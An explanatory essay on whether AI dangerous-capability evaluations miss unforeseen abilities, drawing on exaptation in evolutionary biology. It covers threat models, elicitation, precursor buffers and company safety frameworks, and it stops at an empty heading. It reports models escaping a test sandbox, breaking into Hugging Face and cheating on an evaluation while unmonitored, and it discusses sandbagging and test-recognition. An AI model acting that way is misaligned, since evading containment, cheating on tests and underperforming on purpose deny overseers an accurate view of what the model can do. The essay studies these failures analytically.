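# Whether AI capability evaluations miss unanticipated advantages, with evidence from exaptation in biology

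## What are capability evaluations and exaptation, and what is the question?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a weapon. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release, basing them on lists of abilities that someone already considers worrying. Exaptation is a term from evolutionary biology for a trait that evolved for one function, or for none, and now serves another. Some exaptations gave organisms an enormous advantage that observers at the time may not have been able to predict. If AI models acquire abilities in a similar way, a list written in advance may leave out the ability that matters most.

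Feathers are the standard biological example of exaptation. Fossils found mainly in Early Cretaceous rocks in China show that some dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers, although naturalists had long thought that feathers, birds and flight originated together. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, conclude that the first feathers were simple filaments, which most likely served for insulation, camouflage or display. Long feathers on the forelimbs did not mean that an animal could fly, either. The biomechanical models in *The wings before the bird* place most non-avian theropods, the dinosaur group from which birds descend, below the physical minimum for powered flight.

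The AI case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. When a user directed it to, the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs that exploited them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this ability to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit training in hacking. Anthropic's testers were already looking for hacking skill and found it before release. The open question is how often a model's decisive ability will be one that nobody was looking for.

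### How an evaluation works

An evaluator begins with a threat model, which describes how an actor could use a capability to cause harm. For example, a small criminal group might use an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in and demand a ransom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that required the company to map the most likely and consequential threat models, and to make a compelling case that it had left out none that carried substantial risk. The review marks the policy down for not explaining how to make that case in practice.

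In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Many impressive skills make no difference to such a path. Musheno pictures a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for a given actor, who already has some rungs of the ladder, such as money, expertise, materials or access. The evaluator wants to know which missing rungs the model adds. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment adds little for someone who has no centrifuges.

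Evaluators can't find this out by letting a model attack a real hospital, so they set a proxy task, which is safe and measurable and stands in for the dangerous one. For hacking, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) separates question sets, which measure what a model knows about security, from practical exercises such as capture-the-flag, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how this British government body has tried to keep pace with the models since 2023 by moving from probing them by chat, to capture-the-flag, to simulated multi-step attacks.

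A proxy task can differ greatly from the harm it stands for. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the multi-stage work.

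The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless. The European Union's code of practice requires developers who sign it to minimise under-elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists methods including extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and prompting. Much of the effort usually goes into a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

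Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold for Mythos Preview. They put the target program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. To spread the search, they had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold interesting bugs, then started separate copies on different files, beginning with the highest ranked. A final copy received each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

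A score means little without a threshold, the level of performance at which the developer has to act. Anthropic's earlier policy added a margin by requiring testers, before clearing a model, to show that it was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible methods for improving finished models.

Testers also want some warning before a model reaches that point, so they watch for a precursor capability, a weaker ability that they expect to appear first. The warning can be short. One of Anthropic's proxy tasks was to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, which was a precursor of a kind, but its near-zero success rate on exploits gave little hint of how often Mythos Preview would succeed.

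The last step is to decide what to do in light of the results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early blueprint for this kind of testing, recommends that the results inform whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, how tightly to secure it and what to tell outsiders. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, so that defenders could start fixing flaws before similar models became widely available.

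### Capability and propensity

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues use a separate kind of test, the alignment evaluation, for what a model tends to do, which is called its propensity. A model with no bad inclination of its own is still dangerous if it obediently helps a criminal, and one that breaks rules to be helpful may be too weak to do much damage.

Capability and propensity can also combine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The models had both the capability to break in and the propensity to do so in order to cheat.

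As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are bad. An evaluator following this rule has to find the capability even if the model would never use it unprompted. Evaluators can also miss a capability because the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, which is a different problem from failing to test for the right capability.

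### Adaptation, exaptation and key innovation

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term because biologists were using "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection had built for its present role and for any feature that is useful now, however it arose. They kept "adaptation" for the narrower sense. Lysozyme, an enzyme in mucus and egg white that dissolves bacterial cell walls, is probably an adaptation for killing bacteria. An exaptation is also useful to its owner, but it arose for other reasons and took on its current role later.

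Some exaptations were first adaptations for something else, as the usual account says of feathers. Others began with no function. Young mammals have unfused joints between the bones of the skull, which help the head through the birth canal and look like an adaptation for birth. Darwin pointed out that the joints are also found in young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg. He concluded that the joints come from the laws of growth and that mammals merely took advantage of them. Gould's *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997) adds the case of snails that brood their young in the hollow that a coiling shell leaves at its centre.

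Traits with no original function matter for prediction because a list of every trait's function would omit them. Gould and Vrba went further, holding that all exaptations originate randomly with respect to their later effects. If so, knowing why a trait arose does not help predict its later use. Someone might still predict that use by examining the trait itself, since a feather's shape and stiffness can be measured even if no animal uses it to fly.

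The older word for much of this was "pre-adaptation". Textbooks used it apologetically, because it suggests that feathers evolved in preparation for flight, and evolution has no foresight. Gould and Vrba objected that if an adaptation is something that selection built for its current use, no feature can be adapted to a use it does not have yet. Before the first flight, feathers were only potential exaptations. An AI evaluator always works at that earlier stage, before the new use appears, and hopes to find a latent ability, one for which a system already has the parts but which it does not yet show.

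Some biologists think the term "exaptation" is unnecessary. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on an evolution blog, describes penguin wings as adaptively modified versions of existing structures and argues that a trait need not be renamed whenever its function changes. The objection to the label has some merit, since Gould and Vrba themselves expected selection to keep modifying a trait after its role changed, making a bird's wing a mixture of exaptation and adaptation. But the dispute doesn't affect forecasting, which depends only on the change of use that both sides accept.

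A key innovation is a trait that lets a lineage use resources or habitats it could not use before. *Novel Tests of the Key Innovation Hypothesis* (2021) uses the example of adhesive toepads, which strengthen some lizards' grip on smooth and vertical surfaces. According to Washington University's summary of the result, *Sticky toes unlock life in the trees*, lizards with toepads rarely leave the trees once they have adapted to them, while lizards without toepads often move to the ground.

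Older definitions of a key innovation also require that the lineage split into new species faster, and some biologists still use them. *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade* (2024) counts a trait as key if it increases diversification, whether or not the animals' way of life changes. *Toxin expression in snake venom evolves rapidly with constant shifts* instead defines a key innovation by entry into new niches, because a single trait is seldom the only reason that one lineage diversifies faster than another. The niche definition suits a comparison with AI better, because a model's danger depends on what it can newly do, regardless of how many successors it has.

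Exaptation describes where a trait came from, while key innovation describes what it made possible, and feathers are plausibly both. Either is important when it brings a gain on an axis of advantage, a dimension of ability on which a gain lets its holder do what rivals or defences cannot match. Gains on most dimensions do not have this effect. A lizard that runs slightly faster on the ground, for example, still competes with other runners. *Tracing evolutionary decoupling of oral and pharyngeal jaws in cichlid fishes* cites a group of Antarctic fishes whose antifreeze proteins let them thrive in sub-zero water where their competitors cannot live. For Mythos Preview, the axis was turning flaws into working attacks, and a comparable gain in essay writing would not have affected people defending networks.

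### Three ways to miss an advantage

The simplest failure is a missing dimension, where the evaluator never listed the ability that matters. A developer would make this mistake by testing only for weapons knowledge in a model that was dangerous because it could hack. So would a naturalist who ranked dinosaurs by speed, teeth and armour but ignored their skin.

Evaluations can also have a missing combination, where testers examine each part separately but never together. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete one. Separate scores for each skill could look tolerable even if the model could already build the whole attack. Flight also depended on a combination of features. Xu and Barrett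 note that long, robust arms, an enlarged brain, higher metabolic rates and other flight-related features evolved at about the same point in the family tree as flight feathers.

Under-elicitation happens when testers choose the right ability to test but fail to draw out the model's best performance. The language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning in steps, could significantly improve its performance. Testers would similarly underrate a lizard with toepads if they tested its climbing on a rough, gently sloping log.

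These failures need different remedies. Better prompting cannot fix a missing dimension, because there is no test in which to use it. Testing more abilities separately does not fix a missing combination, which needs an end-to-end test, meaning a test of a whole harmful or useful outcome. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threat models and unrealised capabilities among the limitations of evaluation, and they expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once. Few people in the field would deny that these failures can happen, but it is much less clear how often they happen and whether anyone catches them in time.

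### What would count as evidence

Gould and Vrba named in advance the fossil that would settle whether feathers evolved before flight: a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds. The feathered, flightless dinosaurs later found in China were close enough to that description to settle the question. We should likewise specify in advance what evidence would settle whether AI capability evaluations miss unanticipated advantages.

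The best evidence that capability evaluations miss unanticipated advantages would be a dated sequence of events. A developer publishes what it tested and releases a model, and someone later discovers in that same model an ability that the tests did not cover and that defences cannot match. If later training supplied the ability, the original tests missed nothing. A surprising but harmless ability would be little evidence of danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that unexpected capabilities are often discovered after deployment, but the same sentence also covers unexpected propensities and limitations, so it supports the claim only loosely.

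A gap in evaluation coverage is a reason for uncertainty, but it does not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point with two sets: $K_{relevant}$, the capabilities and behaviours that matter in a given context, and $K_{assessed}$, those that evaluators have adequately characterised. The remainder, $K_{relevant} \setminus K_{assessed}$, is a concept rather than a list of known capabilities, and it may contain something terrible or nothing of interest.

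Evidence against the claim would be cases in which an ability that nobody had aimed for showed up on an existing test. Mythos Preview is one such case. Shevlane and colleagues had put cyber-offence on their list three years earlier, and Anthropic measured the skill before release. But the standard tests weren't enough. The model had mostly saturated Anthropic's benchmarks, meaning that its scores were too near the top to be very informative, so the testers had it look for unknown flaws in real software. A review of many past models would be stronger evidence than any single case. If it found that nearly every ability that later mattered had already shown up in broad testing, there would be much less reason to worry.

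The absence of known misses is by itself weak evidence that evaluations work, because we would also expect it if misses took a long time to discover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

Biology can contribute evidence about whether people can predict which traits will prove decisive. Such traits are easy to name afterward, so the question is whether someone who examined the animals beforehand, with the measurements possible then, would have picked them out. If the answer is usually no, that is a reason to trust lists of capabilities less, but only a modest one, because an evaluator can copy a model, alter it and test it thousands of times, which was not possible with the animals.

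## How do developers choose what to test for, and can the list be complete?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own short list of dangerous capabilities and publish it in a safety framework, a policy that also sets out what the company will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers four domains.

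| Framework | Capabilities or risks on the list |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon; help with new kinds; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development in key domains |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capability; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research together with misalignment |

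### How the categories got there

The companies chose these categories by judgement and have revised them often. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A year later the company reduced this to a checkpoint that only prompts more testing. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and no longer thought this one called for stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could bring advances faster than anyone can assess them. In March 2025 it added one for help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic set the current four in a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 and has since adjusted two of them.

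Developers may test only part of a category on their list. Anthropic's research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Developers can also test for abilities that aren't on the list. Anthropic measured hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview dangerous, although none of the four thresholds covers it.

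According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI puts a capability on its main list only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. It puts less well understood abilities into separate Research Categories, which include autonomous replication and sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests. Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, since developers can't set a threshold for something they can't measure, but it keeps abilities that nobody can test for yet off the main list.

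Developers can also drop a category and later bring it back. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, and the 2025 version dropped it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the company for downgrading and excluding key risk areas. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices line up with Californian and European law. It has a section on harmful manipulation, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control.

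The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The next version added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, which AI News' *DeepMind expands frontier safety framework with new AI risk domains* describes as the power to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version merges misalignment with machine-learning research.

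Developers also change their frameworks after incidents. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates back to 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, so the company had identified the right ability but misjudged how much of it the model had.

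The three lists resemble one another and the law, but this does not confirm that they cover what matters, because lists with a common origin tend to share omissions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### What the rules require about unlisted risks

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to state in each one the criteria it used to choose its threat models. This is a weaker requirement than the case for completeness in its earlier policy, because a developer can state its criteria without showing that they work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does argue that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, as one of eight claims in its case about misaligned models. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities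 might change suddenly as models grow.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a standing process for finding "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody has yet identified. Its Research Categories of 2025 serve a different purpose, since they contain only risks that someone has already named. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "systematic risk identification", and its current framework makes this the first step in managing risk.

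The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct provision for finding unanticipated risks. Developers who sign it must always assess four named risks: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also run a structured search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their model evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties.

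How well they must search is less clear. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code does not define this term and that experts do not agree on what it means. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident down into component failures and assign a probability to each, because they know the components and roughly how each can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this condition does not hold for general-purpose models in open-ended environments. They describe one attempt to adapt the method, in which assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and areas of impact, and trace paths to harm both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. This should turn up dangers that assessors would miss if they considered only their favourite scenarios,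 though the taxonomy may also be incomplete.

SB 53, which is less demanding, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of the listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes dangers that nobody could have foreseen, although developers must report certain serious incidents after they happen.

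These rules require some developers to look beyond their lists, but none requires a developer to prove that a list is complete, which is probably impossible.

### What a clean result assumes

If a model breaks into a practice network during testing, it can break into at least that network. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Their earlier 2024 paper, *Declare and Justify*, argues that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions they rely on when tests find no dangerous capabilities, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate.

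An evaluator can conclude that a model is safe from tests that found no dangerous capability only if the threat models include every serious route to harm, each proxy task is a good guide to the real one, and elicitation brought out the best performance a user could get. To conclude that the next, larger model will also be safe, the evaluator also has to assume that a precursor capability would have appeared before a dangerous one.

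The assumption that evaluations elicit a model's full abilities has been wrong by a wide margin. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold, Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked even basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, though it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

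Better elicitation is also limited in finding abilities that developers haven't listed. An evaluator who suspects that a model is performing below its ability can fine-tune it on examples of the task, which works for known types of software flaw. But no training examples exist for a type of flaw that no human has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomes might notice biological threats that people overlook. Their conjecture illustrates how a model's knowledge could differ enough from a human's that human threat modelling would fail.

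To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities that attackers could find, not every ability the model has. They may also have advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this approach could work in principle, provided that nobody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The standard is much harder to meet for a misaligned model acting on its own, because it may use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

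The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. The report adds that models have become better at telling tests apart from real use. Tests can also overstate risk. In the virus research that CSIS described, AI looked more helpful on the paper test than in the laboratory trial. The evaluation gap is therefore good evidence that proxy tasks mislead, but only weak evidence that developers have left important abilities off their lists.

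### When a precursor gives no warning

Developers can test only the models they have, but they also have to decide whether to train a larger one. According to the precursor argument, if a weaker ability always appears well before the dangerous one, and tests show no sign of the weaker ability, the developer can safely continue until the next test.

How often a developer must test depends on how much a model's scale grows between the precursor and the dangerous ability. Scale here means effective compute, the amount of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose the precursor appears at scale $p$ and the dangerous ability at scale $gp$, and the developer tests each time scale grows by a factor of $k$. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test and the next test comes at about $kp$, so the warning arrives in time only if $k < g$.

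Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a test at every fourfold increase in scale ($k = 4$) and a sixfold buffer ($g = 6$). The late test then comes at $4p$ and the danger at $6p$, so scale can increase another 1.5-fold after the test before reaching the danger.

The argument fails if the gap is shorter than expected. If $g$ is really 3, a model can pass the danger point at $3p$ before anyone runs the test at $4p$. More frequent tests would help, since they reduce $k$.

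Testing for precursors fails more seriously when the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, because $g$ then equals 1 and no schedule of tests gives any warning. Barnett and Thiergart note that this could happen if some third factor produced both abilities, or if one improvement in elicitation raised both at the same time. In Project Naptime, the test score jumped while the model's training stayed the same, which shows how abrupt such an improvement can be. Evolution experiments have also produced abilities from earlier parts that gave no outward sign of what they would become.

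Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In the accompanying review, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Eighteen months later, Mythos Preview was far better than the previous model at writing Firefox exploits. This is only one proxy task and one change of model, but the buffer was meant to cover jumps of this kind.

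These failures are possible, but Barnett and Thiergart do not show how common they are. Developers sometimes recognize a danger before release. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach it and that releasing the model would require stronger safeguards. But by then, another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face during testing. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that if a model acts on its own, training it and using it internally can be dangerous before anyone has finished evaluating it.

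### Is a complete list impossible in principle?

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance. Their example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, stab someone or, tied to a pole, spear fish. Each use depends on what else is around and what the user wants, so every new object or goal can add another. The uses also have no natural order that would let someone generate them one after another. They conclude that no procedure can list them all, and that the same holds for the parts of organisms. A biologist who knew everything about an early fish's lung still could not have listed everything it might become, including the swim bladder that now keeps many fish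 buoyant.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman apply the idea to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argue that an algorithm works only within the possibilities its programmers defined, so it cannot discover truly new opportunities for action and therefore cannot achieve general intelligence of the human kind. If they were right, evaluators could worry a little less, because new uses would come only from a model's users.

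Mythos Preview is a difficult case for this view. A software exploit resembles an exaptation because it uses code in a way its programmers never intended, and the model found many exploits that no person had found. Roli and his colleagues could answer that people supplied the goal and that the model had learned from human hackers. Even so, a list of methods to test for can't be complete if an algorithm can find unlisted ways to reach a goal that people give it.

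Whether a complete list of uses is impossible also depends on how one describes a use. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can produce $100{,}000^{1000}$, or $10^{5000}$, different texts of 1,000 pieces. The list of these texts is finite, and a computer could in principle start printing it. But nobody could read it all, and it would not show which texts are dangerous, since that depends on who has them and what equipment they own. Kauffman's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about useful lists than about all possible lists.

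*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, makes a related argument that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" on AI research. Ideas that score badly lose attention and funding, although some of them would later prove decisive. In the late 1990s, for example, neural networks did worse on the benchmarks of the day than a rival method, support vector machines. Researchers shifted to support vector machines, but neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Graphics chips, which engineers built to draw images, made it feasible to train large networks.

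The paper is about research ideas, which may disappear if neglected, whereas a dangerous model keeps an ability that nobody tested. Lotfi and colleagues claim that no quantitative evaluation method can foresee exaptations, but their cases show only that researchers failed to foresee some. The speed of graphics chips at parallel arithmetic, for instance, could be measured before anyone trained a large network on them. Lotfi and colleagues also concede that nobody can observe the lost ideas, so the size of the loss is unknown.

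An evaluator could reply that she needs a list of harms, which is much shorter than a list of uses. A guard at a stadium gate takes away a screwdriver without considering all its possible uses, because she cares about a few outcomes, such as people getting hurt. SB 53 takes a similar approach by counting deaths and dollars of damage. So does an end-to-end test. If it checks whether a model can get into a network, it doesn't matter whether anyone had thought of the model's method.

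This reply works well for hacking, where testers can build a realistic target and let the model attack it. It works less well for a pandemic, because nobody can run that test to the end. Evaluators therefore go back to proxy tasks, each of which is built around a particular route. A test on recovering a virus, for example, covers someone who starts with a known virus but may miss a route that begins elsewhere. Failing an end-to-end test is also weak evidence about routes that the test environment did not allow. If the model has no access to people, for instance, the test cannot measure whether it would have persuaded an employee to reveal a password.

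Harms are open-ended too, because they depend on what a society has come to rely on. Nobody could have listed cryptocurrency theft before cryptocurrency existed. An evaluator can guard against this by using more general entries, such as "many people die", which will probably cover every future catastrophe of that kind. But a developer can't test a model for "many people die" without first choosing a way it might happen, and so faces the problem of listing uses again.

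None of this shows how much danger the list misses. Kauffman's argument applies to screwdrivers as much as to AI models, yet the police can anticipate most of what a burglar will do with a screwdriver. They have a long record of burglars using screwdrivers, though, and evaluators have no such record for a new AI model.

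## Which traits turned out to matter in the history of life?

Biologists have a long historical record, which AI evaluators lack. They know which groups of organisms ended up with many species and which traits those groups have, so they can check whether the traits that look important were associated with success. They usually measure success by diversification, the rate at which a lineage splits into new species minus the rate at which its species die out. A key innovation in the older sense should raise that rate. Several of the most celebrated traits in evolution don't clearly raise it, and others seem to raise it only in combination with another trait or after a change in the organism's surroundings.

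### How biologists test a trait

The simplest test compares sister groups, two lineages that split from the same ancestor and are therefore equally old. If the group with the trait has more species than the group without it, the difference can't come from having more time. *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* (Rabosky and Goldberg, 2015) describes an early example from 1988, in which Charles Mitter and his colleagues found 13 pairs of insect groups where one group ate plants and its sister did not. The plant-eaters had more species in 11 pairs. If diet made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 11 heads in 13 tosses is $92/8192$, or about 1%.

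The test only works for traits that evolved repeatedly. Suppose a trait arose five times and the group with the trait was larger every time. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance, in either direction, is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, which is just above the usual 5% cut-off. A trait therefore needs at least six separate origins for the test to give a significant result, so the test can't assess the many famous traits that arose only once.

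To get more out of the data, biologists turned to models that use the whole family tree, including the order and dates of its branches. A widely used one is BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction). It gives species without the trait a speciation rate $\lambda_0$ and an extinction rate $\mu_0$, gives species with the trait the rates $\lambda_1$ and $\mu_1$, and lets lineages gain or lose the trait at rates $q_{01}$ and $q_{10}$. Biologists fit the model once with $\lambda_0 = \lambda_1$ and once with the two free to differ. If the second version fits better by more than chance would explain, they conclude that the trait is associated with faster or slower speciation.

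Rabosky and Goldberg tested whether body size affects speciation in whales, counting a species as small if its adults average less than about 3.5 metres. Small whales appeared to speciate faster, with a p-value of 0.02. They then simulated the evolution of 400 traits on the same whale tree, none of which affected speciation. The test found a significant effect for more than 77% of these traits, when a sound test would find one for about 5%. They also tested the number of letters in each species' Latin name. Name length appeared to affect speciation in more than 69% of their trees for each of four groups of vertebrates, and in 60 of the 61 fish trees.

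The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them* explains that this can happen because some branches of real trees speciate faster than others for reasons unrelated to the trait. Neither version of the model allows for those reasons, so both are wrong, but the version with two rates can absorb some of the variation and tends to fit the data better. A significant result is then good evidence that rates vary, but poor evidence that the trait is the cause. Newer models add a hidden factor that can also change the rates, so the trait's effect is tested against a fairer alternative.

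In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn described a related problem with traits that arose only once. Milk evolved in an ancestor of all living mammals, and thousands of species have inherited it. If mammals also speciated quickly for some other reason, a test that treats every branch of the tree as independent evidence could wrongly attribute the fast speciation to milk, even though milk evolved only once. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, argue that this problem affects nearly every method biologists use to find associations on family trees. Accounting for hidden factors only partly solves it because, according to the course text *SSE methods*, a single change can still lend a hypothesis substantial support.

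The tests can also miss a real effect. If a trait arises long before the burst of new species it eventually makes possible, most lineages that carry it in the meantime will look ordinary, and the statistics may show no link.

### The second jaws of fishes

Most bony fishes have a second set of jaws in the throat, the pharyngeal jaws, which process food after the mouth catches it. In wrasses, cichlids, damselfishes and a few other groups, the lower throat jaw is a single bone that hangs from the skull in a sling of muscle, and the upper bones slide against the skull on a mobile joint. These fishes can crush snails and grind up tough plants. In 1973 the biologist Karel Liem proposed that the stronger throat jaws had freed the mouth to specialise in catching prey, and for decades biologists treated them as a classic example of a key innovation.

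Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009), in *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, tested the idea on the labrids, a family of roughly 600 species that includes the wrasses and parrotfishes. They built a dated family tree of 131 species. If the jaws had set off a burst of evolution, new species should have appeared quickly at first and then more slowly as the available ways of life filled up. The early labrids diversified at a roughly constant rate. Diversification sped up twice, much later. One acceleration came about 30 million years after the jaws evolved and accounts for over 40% of today's labrids outside the parrotfishes. The other came in two young genera of parrotfish, *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*.

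Parrotfishes have a further modification, a throat mill that grinds algae and coral skeletons. When Alfaro and colleagues ran BiSSE, lineages with the mill seemed to speciate four times as fast as other labrids (0.234 against 0.059 new species per lineage per million years). They suspected that the two fast genera were producing the whole effect, and when they reran the test without those genera, the rates were 0.053 with the mill and 0.057 without it.

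They suggest that sexual selection explains the two genera better, since males and females there differ strikingly in colour. This explanation fits the data better, but they coded the colour difference as present in exactly the branch where they had already found the acceleration. The evidence again comes from a single event, so it tests colour no more strictly than it tested the mill.

Liem's idea also implied that fishes with the modified jaws should have more varied mouths. *A classic key innovation constrains oral jaw functional diversification in fishes* (Roberts-Hugghis, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite, based on high-speed footage of 689 feeding strikes by 228 species. Fishes without the modified jaws were 3.4 times as varied in head shape and 4.7 times as varied in how much the head changes shape during a strike. Some of this difference may come from the sample,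 since the fishes without the modified jaws belonged to 39 families and those with them to only four. But the mouths of fishes without the modified jaws also evolved faster, which the broader sample explains less easily.

The modified jaws did give fish access to new food. Roberts-Hugghis and colleagues note that lineages with these jaws have switched to hard and tough prey at exceptional rates. The jaws are therefore a key innovation by the niche definition, even though they fail the older definition in the labrids. A naturalist who examined the first fish with such jaws could have predicted that it would crush snails, but would have had no obvious way to tell that one branch of its descendants would multiply 30 million years later.

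### Four famous traits of wasps, ants and bees

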